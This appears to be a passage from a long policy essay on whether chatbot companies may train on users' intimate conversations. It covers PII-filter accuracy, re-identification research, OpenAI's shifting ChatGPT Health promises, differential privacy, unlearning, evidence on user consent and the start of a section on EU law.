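The best-documented filter is Privacy Filter, which OpenAI runs on chats before Project Lily's reviewers see them. Anyone can download a version of it, but OpenAI itself uses a fine-tuned version, so the published results may not match how well the filter works on ChatGPT conversations.

The filter gives every token in a text one of 33 labels. One label means that the token isn't part of a personal detail. The other 32 cover eight kinds of detail: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, identifying dates, account numbers and "secrets", which here means passwords and software access keys, not private matters such as an affair. Each kind has four labels, for the beginning, middle and end of a detail and for a detail only one token long. A second step chooses the most plausible sequence of labels, so that the filter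 masks a whole phone number and not just its middle.

On a large set of artificial texts, the filter found 98% of the tokens that belonged to personal details, and 94% of the tokens it marked did belong to such details. These are good results, but the chance of missing something grows with the number of details. If someone's chats contain 50 personal details and the filter has an independent 2% chance of missing each one, the chance that it finds all 50 is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

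OpenAI also reports harder tests in its April 2026 model card. One varied whether a short English text included a clue, such as "my home landline number", before or after the detail. The table shows what share of each kind of detail the filter found.

| Detail | No clue | Clue after the detail | Clue before the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 96.2% | 97.4% | 100% |
| Name | 88.5% | 95.5% | 99.4% |
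| Phone number | 31.8% | 57.4% | 91.9% |
| Date | 22.0% | 49.6% | 89.4% |
| Address | 21.4% | 36.8% | 41.4% |
| All eight kinds | 58.4% | 70.5% | 86.3% |

A chat usually supplies more context than a bare number, so the first column understates how well the filter would work in most conversations. Even with a clue, though, the filter missed more than half of the addresses, which is worrying. It also did worse when the clue came much earlier in the conversation. In one test, a user explained that "marigold" would stand for an account number, and the filter missed the number more often the later it appeared.

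The filter also struggled with medical and legal questions. Before fine-tuning, it found about 80% of the personal details in a set of artificial consultations, and only 41% of what it marked counted as correct. The 41% figure is partly unfair, because the dataset counted only the asker's own details, so masking anyone else's name was scored as an error. After fine-tuning on a tenth of the training examples, both figures rose to 96%. OpenAI's internal version may therefore do much better on chats than the public one.

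OpenAI doesn't claim that the filter makes text anonymous. It warns that the filter can miss uncommon names, names that follow regional customs, and initials, and it recommends keeping human review for sensitive material. But many users would object to a person reviewing their intimate chats.

In *You're in control*, Microsoft promises to remove identifying details from Copilot chats before training but gives no accuracy figure. Microsoft also advises people not to give Copilot information that might reveal their health status or sexual orientation if they wouldn't want the company to use it. That advice gives users little reason to rely on the removal, though it doesn't show that the removal fails, because it also applies to uses other than training.

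### A story can identify someone without a name

Even a filter that made no mistakes would leave a lot behind. Suppose someone writes:

"I'm Hannah Weller and I teach cello at a boarding school in Aldercombe. My twin brother drowned in the school lake on 14 March. Since then I've been taking the oxycodone he left behind, and the headmaster, who is my ex-husband, has started to notice."

With every name, place and date masked, the text becomes:

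"I'm NAME and I teach cello at a boarding school in TOWN. My twin brother drowned in the school lake on DATE. Since then I've been taking the oxycodone he left behind, and the headmaster, who is my ex-husband, has started to notice."

Any of her colleagues would recognize her. A stranger could search for news of a drowning at a school, then look up who teaches cello there. The filter still worked correctly, because OpenAI designed it to keep context that isn't strongly linked to a person. Without that context, the message would be useless for teaching a model how to respond to her.

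Language models have made this sort of detective work cheap. In 2023, Staab and colleagues showed that models could infer Reddit users' location, income and other personal traits from ordinary comments, with up to 85% accuracy on the first guess. In newer studies, researchers let models search the web and ask them to name the person. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They summarized each person's posts, removed direct identifiers and gave the result to a model with web search. The model correctly named 226 people, or 67%, and was right in 90% of the cases where it offered a name. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

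Those users had all linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, so they were probably easier to find than people who were trying to stay anonymous. A second test used scientists' interviews with an AI interviewer, which Anthropic had published in partly redacted form. The model appeared to identify 9 of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. Lermen and colleagues had no confirmed identities to compare these matches against, so they checked them by hand.

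In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) avoided that problem by having a model write 822 interviews about using AI at work, each based on public facts about a real person. They then tested defences on 143 interviews whose subjects at least one of 12 model set-ups had already identified. Masking names and similar details changed only 0.42% of the characters. It lowered the set-ups' average success rate from 75.1% to 62.0%, but at least one set-up still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews.

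The 85.3% applies to people with a public web presence whom a model had already found once. Among 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had anonymized, Wen and Li could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. That is probably closer to the risk an ordinary chatbot user faces from a stranger with a search engine, although some people may have been identifiable even though the researchers couldn't confirm a match. Neither figure covers the risk from Hannah's colleagues, who wouldn't need a search to recognize her.

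Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better than masking them. It cut average success to 34.2% and defeated every set-up in 44 of the 143 interviews. Some models flagged the contradictions but labelled them transcription errors. This method suits training on chats better than research, because a model can learn how to answer Hannah just as well if her chat is changed to say that she teaches chemistry and her brother died in a car crash. But the company would have to leave the drug unchanged, or the model might learn to give dangerous advice.

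A chat can also reveal things its author never stated. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which ChatGPT users described their own demographics, then asked a model to infer those details from the remaining messages. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false matches, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. It also made systematic mistakes. It misclassified half of the women as men, often because they discussed technical subjects, and put no user aged 45 or over in the correct age bracket. A company that used such guesses could reveal private facts about some people and attach false descriptions to others.

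Mental health conversations reveal more. For *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), Wang, Keedy and colleagues took 240 profiles from a US health survey and had a model play each person in a chat, telling it to treat personal information as private. A second model could infer between 33% and 41% of a profile's 21 attributes, and its first guesses were right 76.5% of the time. The simulated users had come to talk about their mental health, so it is not very surprising that all but one of the chats exposed at least one sensitive mental health attribute. Real users might be more or less careful than a model playing them, but the simulated users disclosed a similar amount to people in real counselling transcripts.

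Commercial filters have the same weakness as OpenAI's. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, 2025) found that Microsoft's Azure tool for removing personal details failed to protect 74% of the information in a medical dataset when an attacker could use apparently harmless facts, such as a person's social activities.

In all these experiments, the attacker already had the text. Someone using a chatbot trained on Hannah's message would first have to get the model to reproduce it, which is hard for a message that appears only once. The limits of filtering therefore matter most when someone can read the filtered chats directly, such as a contractor, an employee or a person who has stolen the dataset.

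### ChatGPT Health and the shrinking promise

A company can avoid relying on filters by keeping certain conversations out of training. On 7 January 2026, OpenAI announced a separate space for health conversations in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* and promised not to train its foundation models on them. Chats, files and memories from the space stayed out of the rest of ChatGPT. On its help page *What is ChatGPT Health?*, OpenAI weakened the promise slightly in one answer by adding "by default", but repeated it without qualification in others.

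ChatGPT's separate space for health conversations had few early users. OpenAI had planned for ChatGPT to suggest moving such conversations there, but even those users had fewer than 30% of theirs in the space, so even perfect protection there would have left most of their health conversations uncovered.

On 23 July, OpenAI launched a new version for US users, who could now connect their medical records or Apple Health data and let ChatGPT draw on them in any conversation. OpenAI also changed its promise about training. In January the promise had covered every conversation in the Health space, but now it covered only conversations that used connected data, regardless of the user's training setting. A woman who described a miscarriage without connecting any records was protected in the original space, but in the new version her ordinary training setting would apply.

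The July promise lasted less than four months. An earlier version of OpenAI's help page on Health, which mentions a change made in September, still contains the promise. It was gone by 19 November, when the company updated its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026). OpenAI still doesn't train its foundation models on the synced records. But if the user's training setting is on, as it is by default, the company may now train on conversations that refer to the records and on content derived from them.

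The remaining exclusion protects less than it seems to. OpenAI won't train on a synced lab report, but it may train on the chat where ChatGPT explains it. ChatGPT's reply could repeat everything important in the report, and replies are the text a model most directly learns to write in post-training.

Users may also not notice when a record enters a conversation. In July, ChatGPT asked before using connected data unless the user had chosen to always allow it. Since September, new connections have followed the user's general plugin permission, which defaults to "Allow low-risk actions" and appears to let ChatGPT read the data without asking. Someone who asks for a restaurant might get a suggestion based on a condition in their medical record, and that chat could then be used for training even though they typed nothing about their health.

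OpenAI says it made the November change to make ChatGPT a better health assistant, and real conversations probably help with that. People can still refuse by turning off "Improve the model for everyone", according to the current version of OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*. But someone who connected their records in August had been told this setting didn't matter. OpenAI says only that it "may" give users additional notice of material changes, and doesn't say whether the new rule covers earlier conversations. Chats from the original space remain in a separate project with the space's old controls. OpenAI gives separate memories as an example of these controls but doesn't mention training.

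Startup Fortune's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026) warned two days after the July launch that OpenAI's terms govern any records people share with ChatGPT, and that the company can update those terms at any time.

### Temporary chats and Sealed Mode

Temporary chats avoid some of these problems because OpenAI doesn't train on them or create memories from them. But people have to choose one before they start, and conversations often become intimate along the way. A student who asks for help with an overdue essay may be describing panic attacks ten minutes later. Temporary chats also don't stay in the user's history, so they don't suit someone who wants to continue the conversation next week.

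Christakis proposes a stronger version called Sealed Mode, a clearly labelled option for sensitive subjects, starting with health and wellbeing. The company would not train on these conversations or use them for advertising. It would keep memories separate, delete chats on a strict schedule, minimise human review and use cryptography to limit its own access. Christakis points to Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp as evidence that this is feasible. Both handle AI requests on servers designed to prevent the company from reading them.

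The technical limits are the most valuable part of the proposal. OpenAI's original Health space already kept memories separate and banned training and advertising, but only the company's promise kept the training ban in place. A company would find it much harder to reverse such a policy for old chats if it had never had a readable copy of them.

It would be hard to get people to use Sealed Mode, as it is with ChatGPT Health. A company could instead seal a conversation automatically when it turns to health, sex or a crisis. The company would sometimes seal a chat about recipes by mistake, but that would do it little harm. More seriously, it could no longer check how its chatbot answers people in danger. It would have to ask users to share those conversations for safety testing, and some might agree.

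### Differential privacy

Differential privacy allows a company to train on intimate chats while limiting how much any one of them can change the model. Let D be the training data, and D′ the same data with one conversation added or removed. M is the training method, which includes some randomness, so the same data can produce different models. S is any set of possible models, such as all those that would complete a certain sentence with Hannah's story. The method is differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

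Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

When ε is close to zero, training is almost equally likely to produce any given model whether or not the company used the conversation. The second number, δ, is a small extra difference allowed between the two probabilities. Developers usually set it far below one in a million.

To meet this condition, developers calculate how much each training example would change the model's parameters at each step and shrink any change above a fixed limit. They then add random noise to the sum of the changes. The model can still learn a pattern that appears in thousands of chats, because those changes add up, but the noise mostly hides an unusual detail from a single confession.

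The limit holds for every possible attack, including future ones. Suppose Hannah's headmaster thinks there is a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that a company trained on a particular message of hers. If ε = 2, and ignoring δ, nothing he does with the model can multiply those odds by more than e², or about 7.4. His suspicion can therefore rise to at most 7.4 / (7.4 + 99), or about 7%. With ε = 10 the multiplier is about 22,000 and his suspicion could rise above 99%, so a company that advertises differential privacy without publishing ε tells users very little about how well they are protected.

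The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If each conversation is a separate record, the values of ε add up across a person's conversations, so the guarantee is weakest for the people who confide most often. Fifty conversations at ε = 2 give a combined ε of 100, and a multiplier of e¹⁰⁰ (a number with 44 digits) is too large to rule anything out. The model might still reveal nothing about that person, but the guarantee would no longer meaningfully limit what it could reveal.

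Developers can fix this by treating everything from one user as a single record and limiting that person's total influence on the model. They then have to add more noise, and need many more users to keep the same quality. Google already does this for the small models that predict the next word on its Gboard phone keyboard, which learn from what people type. But no level of per-user protection covers a secret that several people tell. If Hannah's ex-husband also asks the chatbot about her drug use, his conversations count as a separate record.

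In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a larger model with 1 billion parameters, all trained with differential privacy. The privacy guarantee was ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. When Google's researchers gave the model the openings of training passages, they detected no memorization. But it performed only about as well as models trained without differential privacy roughly five years earlier. It is also much smaller than the models behind leading chatbots.

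VaultGemma's guarantee applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens, or around 750 words. If a developer used the same method on chats, the guarantee could be weak for a long conversation. A conversation of 3,000 tokens would take up at least three sequences. With three, its combined ε would be 6, and the headmaster's suspicion could rise from 1% to about 80%.

Companies could reduce the loss of quality by using differential privacy only in post-training. The model would first learn language from other text without differential privacy, so it would have much less to learn from the chats. This would also protect the stage where the model is most likely to memorize chats. Companies could also train a model with differential privacy to write artificial conversations, and use those instead of the real ones. The privacy guarantee carries over to anything made from that model's output, as long as nobody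 goes back to the original chats. But the artificial text may be poor. Xin found that differential privacy somewhat reduced re-identification and made the resulting text significantly less useful.

Part of this loss is unavoidable because differential privacy works by limiting what a model can learn from any one chat, including the unusual ones that make real chats so useful. A model could still learn how people commonly describe a relapse, but it would learn much less from the only user who described one in a particular way, even if that description was important.

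Differential privacy also protects only what comes out of training. The company still has the original chats, and contractors can read them if its rules allow it.

### Removing a chat after training

If a user withdraws permission after a model is trained, the surest remedy is to retrain it without that user's chats, but doing this for each request is far too expensive for a large model. Researchers have therefore developed unlearning methods, which adjust a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain text. A simple version trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely, while also training it on other text to preserve its general abilities.

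Unlearning often hides information without removing it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) found that models trained to keep their general abilities during unlearning retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. Storing the models' parameters less precisely, a routine way to make them cheaper to run, raised the figure to 83%. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) found that retraining models after unlearning on some of the removed facts restored 88% of their original accuracy on other removed facts.

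A more promising method trains a second model to imitate the first one after unlearning. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee et al., 2025) found that the copy learns the visible behaviour but picks up much less of the hidden knowledge. One variant was about as resistant to relearning as a model trained from scratch without the data, and used 60 to 80% as much computing power as that training. Using that much computing power could be worthwhile to remove a dangerous skill, but not to remove one person's messages. The experiments dealt with broad facts and abilities, so they don't show how well the method would remove a single private story.

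Borkar and colleagues found that removing some personal details from the training data and retraining could cause the model to memorize other personal details. A company that honoured one person's withdrawal would therefore need to test the retrained model for everyone else's details.

The company has to find the chats before it can do any of this. OpenAI and Anthropic both separate some training copies from the user's account, which protects the user from reviewers and thieves. But the company may then be unable to tell which copies to remove when a user asks. It could keep a protected list linking copies to accounts, but the list would itself be a privacy risk.

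Companies replace their models often, so instead of unlearning, they could take the simpler step of leaving withdrawn chats out of the next model and promising a date for retiring the old one. If they used intimate chats only in post-training, they could also go back to the model from before that stage and repeat the stage without the withdrawn chats, at a fraction of the cost of starting again. They could do this every few months, handling withdrawal requests in batches.

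## Have users really consented?

Most users have accepted terms that allow training, but few have given the kind of consent a doctor or researcher would need. Ethicists usually treat consent as valid if people have the relevant information, understand it, choose freely, agree to a specific purpose and can later withdraw. Most large chatbot companies do fairly well on free choice, because people can refuse training and keep using the service, but much worse on understanding and withdrawal.

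### What users know

Companies explain in privacy policies and help pages how they use conversations for training, but many users don't know about it. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a week. Of these, 53.8% did not know that companies could use their data to improve a model, and another 10.5% believed that companies did not do this. Only 14.1% knew they could opt out.

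That survey dates from mid-2024, and people could have learned more since then. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 US adults in June 2026 suggests that many haven't, as 53% did not know or weren't sure that most chatbots train on conversations by default. DuckDuckGo has an interest in this result because it markets a rival chat service as private, and its sample included people who don't use chatbots. The two surveys can't show a trend, but neither suggests that most users know.

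People who confide in chatbots may also assume they have protections they lack. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 21 Americans who used general chatbots for mental health support. Seven believed that health privacy rules such as HIPAA, the main US law on medical records, covered their chats, but those rules generally don't. Thirteen said they never read privacy policies.

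Even people who know about training may misunderstand it. The same team asked about nine privacy controls in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), a study of 354 Americans who use chatbots for emotional support. One participant was unsure whether their information "trains only my chatbot or everyone's chatbot". Someone who believes it trains only their own chatbot has agreed to something more like a memory feature than to training a shared model.

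*Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh, 2025) quotes a Reddit user who noticed that ChatGPT's switch for allowing training on conversations used to mention "model training" and now offers only to "improve the model for everyone". The new name is accurate, but it describes the benefit and leaves out what the user gives up.

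### What it means when users leave training on

When users leave training on, a company can count that as agreement only if they know they can object. In Grosse and Ebert's sample, at most 14.1% knew this. Some of the others might have been happy to contribute, but the company couldn't tell that from their leaving training on.

No large provider appears to publish the share of its users who opt out of training. The closest figure comes from Kwesi and colleagues, who found that 14% of participants asked about a training opt-out had used one for emotional conversations, while 46% of those asked about deleting conversations had done so. Each participant rated only four of the nine controls, so the 14% represents about 22 people.

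People are generally more likely to end up with an option if it is preselected, although the size of this effect varies a lot. *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (Johnson, Bellman and Lohse, 2002), an early study of privacy choices, found that 88.5% of people agreed to a request when they had to answer yes or no, but only 44.2% agreed when doing nothing counted as a refusal.

This result may not be reliable. *Defaults versus framing* (Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues, 2023) repeated the 2002 study and found no evidence of a default effect. FORRT's *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists this failed replication and one mixed result from 2022. The two reports have the same lead author and similar titles, so they may describe the same project.

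People in survey experiments are shown the question, while chatbot users may never open the menu that contains the training switch. Evidence from real settings is therefore more relevant, and it suggests that defaults have a very large effect. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) examined 3.4 million websites, mostly in central Europe, for signals asking AI developers not to train on their content. When a company that builds or hosts websites turned the signal on by default, 60% to 95% of its customers' sites had it, compared with at most 2.1% when site owners had to turn it on themselves.

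Website owners aren't chatbot users, and different companies may attract different customers, but customers' preferences alone can't easily explain a gap that large. The gap also means that if chatbot companies switched to a no-training default, they couldn't treat silence as an objection. Most people would probably leave that default in place too, including some who would have agreed to training if asked.

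Showing people the training opt-out helps, but they may still choose without much thought. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), students saw the opt-out in a panel beside the chat. Four opted out and five left training on, mostly without giving a reason. One of the five first said, "I would opt out of this", then read a description based on ChatGPT's own and decided to keep sharing. The description may have corrected a misunderstanding or simply been persuasive.

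### Free choice, purpose and withdrawal

Free choice is the condition that ChatGPT and Claude come closest to meeting. Their users can refuse training without paying or losing an important feature. Gemini users who refuse training lose their chat history, so their choice is less free. Ten of the 21 people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed said that professional help was too expensive or otherwise out of reach, so telling them to avoid chatbots would give them little choice.

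"Improving the model" is much too broad a purpose. It could mean better answers about panic attacks or a better sales assistant for a bank, and a user might gladly contribute to one but not the other. The principle of purpose limitation says that companies should use data only for the purpose they collected it for, but King and colleagues describe it as underdeveloped for language models.

Researchers who ask for the same data usually have to be more specific. Before participants in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) exported their ChatGPT histories, they read a form that described the study's purpose, the data it needed, the main risk and their right to withdraw. Even this form allowed open-ended use of de-identified data in future research. But participants knew which project they were joining, and they had to export their histories before researchers received anything.

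Withdrawing consent affects only future training, because a company can't easily remove a chat's influence from a finished model. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024), which deals with messaging services, recommends telling people clearly that models will keep whatever they have already learned. Chatbot users need to know this before they confide in a chatbot, because afterwards it may be too late to act on it.

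### Which uses people accept

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed survey experiment on what users consider acceptable. Among 300 Americans who used ChatGPT at least monthly, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for emails or social media posts but lower than for text messages. Participants rated the statement that their chats would stay private at 40 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100.

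Many had discussed sensitive subjects anyway. Nearly half (47%) had asked for health or wellness advice, 35% had discussed their finances, 27% had sought mental health support and 21% had talked about personal relationships. Only 6% reported sexual or erotic conversations, but people may be reluctant to admit to them even in an anonymous survey.

The researchers then showed each person 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations with another organization. The scenarios varied at random in seven ways:

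- who received the chats, such as a hospital, an insurer or a big technology company
- where the recipient was based
- the purpose, which in some cases was training future AI models
- which conversations they received
- whether the user had been asked, told or neither
- whether the chats were anonymized
- whether personal details had been removed

Participants rated how appropriate each use was, and the average was 37.6 out of 100, where 50 was neutral. The estimated rating was still only 41.4 for a scenario in which a US hospital asked for consent, anonymized the chats, removed personal details and used them to improve people's experience with AI. Changing the purpose to training AI models made no detectable difference.

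Only the handling of the data clearly affected the score. Failing to tell people lowered it by 4.2 points, leaving personal details in by 2.0, and not anonymizing the chats by 1.4. All three together would lower it by about 7.5 points, so good handling makes sharing less objectionable but still not acceptable to the average participant.

Tran and colleagues conclude that being asked for consent in advance matters most. Their figures don't quite support this, because being told about the collection scored only 0.4 points lower than being asked, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants in the experiment objected to secrecy but did not clearly prefer being asked to being told. They may have doubted that either would protect them.

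The respondents were more willing to share their data when they got something in return. They gave an average rating of 62.9 to letting a chatbot use their chat history to personalize answers, but 16.6 to letting it access their email. They were roughly neutral about using chats to improve search results. This fits a distinction between using people's words to help them and passing those words on for other purposes.

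The scenarios didn't cover the most common case, in which the company that runs the chatbot trains its own model on users' conversations. People might mind that less than having their conversations passed to someone else. When DuckDuckGo asked more directly about training on conversations, 58% of respondents were uncomfortable with it, but a large minority weren't.

### Why intimate conversations are harder to consent to

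People in distress can't easily study data terms. One person interviewed by Kwesi and colleagues said that "someone in crisis isn't going to stop and think to enable a VPN". Seven others accepted that sharing might harm them later but cared more about immediate relief. Gross and van Kolfschooten similarly object to telling vulnerable users to read the terms and adjust their settings, which they call an arduous process.

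People in distress can still make decisions, and choosing relief tonight over a small risk next year may be sensible. But ChatGPT users don't have to choose between them, because they can get the same relief with training turned off. If they leave training on only because they were too upset to look for the switch, the company can't infer from their decision to seek help whether they agree to training.

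What people tell a chatbot can also change after they accept the terms. A man might sign up in March to plan a holiday and leave training on because he doesn't expect to share anything private. If he returns to the same chat in October to cancel the hotel, and ends up explaining that his wife has left and that he hasn't slept for four nights, the setting he chose in March still applies.

A chatbot can draw out much more than a form would. King and colleagues point out that the back-and-forth of a conversation may increase the range and depth of what people disclose. If the man types "I need to cancel", a sympathetic chatbot may ask whether he is all right, whereas a form would just collect his booking number. People may also find a chatbot easier to confide in because, as a woman told Kwesi and colleagues, "it's not gonna judge me".

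Privacy controls can add to this effect. In the later survey by Kwesi and colleagues, 116 of the 354 participants said controls, particularly deletion, would help them share more openly. Slightly more (121) doubted the controls would work as promised, and 40 expressed both views. A control that protects people less than they think may therefore leave them more exposed than no control would.

### The people who never had a choice

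Intimate disclosures usually involve other people. The woman who told a chatbot about her relapse also revealed that her husband was being deceived, that a colleague was having an affair and that someone she knew was an Alcoholics Anonymous sponsor. None of them accepted the chatbot's terms. They can't turn training off for a conversation they don't know about, and the company has no practical way to ask for their consent.

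This doesn't mean she did anything wrong. People have always discussed their partners and parents with friends, priests and therapists without asking permission. A rule against it would be cruel to someone trying to work out whether a partner is abusive. But a friend who hears about the husband doesn't normally use the story to build a product, and the woman can't consent on his behalf to a company doing so.

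The problem would remain even if every user read every policy. Masking names doesn't fully solve it either, because a user's story can still identify the people in it.

### Is individual consent the right test?

Several theories of privacy explain why clicking "Accept" does little to settle whether users have consented. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that information can't be sorted simply into private and public, because each social setting has its own norms about who may pass on what. In her view, sharing information in ways that break those norms violates people's privacy. A patient expects a doctor to tell a specialist about a miscarriage, but not the patient's employer.

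Applying the theory means identifying what kind of information is shared, whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it and under what conditions. The woman tells her sponsor about the affair in confidence, but when she tells a chatbot, the company receives the same facts under a condition she may not know about, which is that it can train on them. Under Nissenbaum's theory, a new use that breaks existing norms may still be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better than those norms do. Training a chatbot to recognize suicidal intent might pass that test, but training it to sell things to lonely people probably wouldn't.

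This theory is hard to apply to chatbots because the norms for using them aren't settled yet. A user may treat one as a diary, a search engine and a therapist in the same hour. The theory also implies that the recipient and purpose should matter a great deal, but in Tran and colleagues' scenarios, the estimated difference between a hospital and an insurer was 0.3 points, with a margin of error of about 2. Participants judging 30 similar scenarios may have stopped paying attention to such details, or they may have rejected any transfer to an outsider.

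In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), the legal scholar Daniel Solove gave a different reason for doubting consent. People deal with too many companies to manage each one's use of their data, and they can't predict how separate facts will combine. Someone might tell a chatbot about nausea in one conversation, ask about employment law in another and look for a larger flat in a third. Together, these messages may reveal a pregnancy that none of them reveals alone. Better notices won't solve this, because the user would have to foresee inferences that even the company hasn't made yet. Solove also saw a danger in taking the decision away from people, since some have good reasons to share.

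Solon Barocas and Nissenbaum went further in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014). They argued that the few who disclose something can reveal it about the many who don't, which they called the "tyranny of the minority". For example, if 50,000 people let a company train on conversations about their eating disorders, it could build a classifier that detects one in people who only ask about recipes and exercise, even if they refused to let the company train on their own conversations.

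In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), Salomé Viljoen argued that data is valuable largely because it shows how one person resembles others, so giving each individual control over their own data gives no say to most of the people that data affects. She proposed that democratic institutions should decide which uses of data are legitimate. Her proposal could justify stricter limits on chatbot companies, but it could also justify training without individual consent if the public benefit were large enough. People with unusual secrets might not want a majority to make that decision for them.

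These theories suggest that consent should have a smaller role. Patients can agree to surgery after a short conversation because medical law and professional duties already rule out most ways a surgeon could exploit them. Chatbot users depend far more on their own consent, because they have fewer other protections if they click "agree" without thinking.

### The case for training by default

Companies nevertheless have a serious argument for training on chats unless users object. Everyone who asks a chatbot about grief or chest pain benefits from what developers learned from earlier conversations, and better answers in a crisis could save lives. The risk that the model will leak any one contributor's secret seems low. The service is often free, and anyone who objects can opt out.

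Five of the 21 people interviewed by Kwesi and colleagues shared freely in part because they hoped to help others. One hoped her data would improve AI a little because "I don't want other people to go through everything that I've gone through". Keeping her conversations out of training to protect her would go against her wishes.

The strongest part of the argument is that opt-in would underrepresent some groups. Kwesi and colleagues note that mental health data often comes from people who are more willing to volunteer it, and may leave out marginalized or privacy-conscious groups. Suppose that 5% of users have survived abuse, and that 10% of them would agree to training, compared with 50% of everyone else. Survivors would then make up only about 1% of contributors, and a model trained on those chats might give survivors worse answers than it gives other people.

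A company could partly correct this by giving the survivors' conversations about five times as much weight. With 100 million users, it would still have half a million survivors to learn from. But weighting can't recover what is distinctive about those who refused, so the company would also need to work with clinicians and support organizations. An opt-out system is also biased, because it loses the people who understand privacy settings best.

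The other parts of the defence are weaker. Training isn't a condition of free access, because free users can opt out, and individual paying subscribers get the same default. The low risk of a leak is a good reason not to panic, but it doesn't address human review or the wishes of people who don't want to contribute. An opt-out that few people know about does little to legitimize the default. The shared benefit is real, but if it is as persuasive as companies think, they could explain it to users and ask for their consent.

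### Other ways to ask

The simplest alternative is opt-in consent. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* recommends it for messaging services, with separate permission for using an AI feature and for training on that use, and recommends asking users again from time to time. A good version for chatbots would show two equally prominent buttons with neither preselected, unlike Anthropic's 2025 pop-up, and would treat closing the window as a refusal.

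The evidence is mixed on whether nearly everyone would refuse if asked, as companies may fear. In *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*, Wildemann and Ambach (2026) let Swiss residents question a chatbot about upcoming ballots, then asked them to donate their anonymized conversations to train an open-source model. Of 205 participants, 91.7% agreed. Offering detailed controls didn't change the rate of agreement, but people who had the controls used them to restrict what the project could do with their data.

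A commercial chatbot company asking for conversations about depression would almost certainly get a smaller share of people to agree. The Swiss participants had chosen to take part in a study, knew that the project was non-commercial and had talked about politics, which is sensitive but usually less painful than a divorce. But a company with hundreds of millions of users could get plenty of conversations even if only 5% agreed.

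A single choice at sign-up would still not solve the problem of conversations that become intimate later. Nine of the 21 people interviewed by Kwesi and colleagues wanted chatbots to detect mental health discussions and offer privacy options at that point. Some evidence suggests that such reminders work. Students who used the privacy panel in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* said it made them more careful about what they typed, and one said they had never realized how much they were sharing. But the students were doing set tasks and weren't in distress.

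A pop-up about training could harm someone in a crisis, because they might stop typing if the chatbot suddenly seemed less private. The company could instead keep the conversation out of training and ask a few days later: "Last week you talked about something personal. May we use that conversation to improve our models?" The user could then decide based on what they had said, which isn't possible at sign-up. If they didn't answer, the conversation would stay out of training.

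Companies could also pay for conversations, as some researchers do. Karnam and colleagues paid each participant $5 for a ChatGPT history of at least 100 conversations. At that rate of five cents or less per conversation, a million conversations would cost at most $50,000. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) also used ChatGPT or Gemini histories that paid volunteers chose to share through a data company.

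Karnam and colleagues promised not to share the data with third parties and to delete it within three years of the project's end. A company that wanted to train on the chats permanently would probably have to offer more. Some participants in the 2026 survey by Kwesi and colleagues complained that they were giving away valuable data "for free", and payment would answer that complaint. But it would appeal most to people who need the money, and five dollars might persuade someone to sell a secret and later regret it. Payment would also do nothing for the other people users talk about, such as a husband or colleague.

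The most protective option is to exclude sensitive topics from training regardless of the user's settings, as Christakis's proposed Sealed Mode would do for conversations held in it. If the company did this automatically, it would protect users who never found the settings and the people they describe. But users who want to contribute these conversations couldn't, detection would be imperfect, and the model would have fewer examples to learn from.

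A company could reduce those drawbacks by combining the designs. It could exclude intimate conversations by default, ask some users afterwards whether it may use a particular one, and pay those who agree. Ordinary chats about spreadsheets could stay under an opt-out, because much less is at stake if a user never notices the setting. Before training on the intimate conversations, the company should still change details that could identify other people, since the user can't consent on their behalf.

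## What does the law require when the user is an adult?

What the law requires depends mainly on where the user lives. In the European Union, a company probably needs explicit consent to train on what someone writes about their depression, although European courts don't appear to have decided this for private chats. In most of the United States, a company can usually train on the same words as long as it doesn't mislead people about it. Washington State has a stricter law on health data. In Canada, regulators found in 2026 that OpenAI should have asked its users first.

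### Europe's two requirements

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to almost anything a company does with personal data, including training a model on it. Article 6 requires every use to have one of six legal bases. The most relevant to chatbots are consent, a contract with the user, and "legitimate interests". A company can rely on legitimate interests if it has a good reason to use the data and people's interests and rights don't outweigh that reason. Article 9 also prohibits companies from using special category data, which includes data about health, sex life and sexual orientation, unless one of ten exceptions applies.

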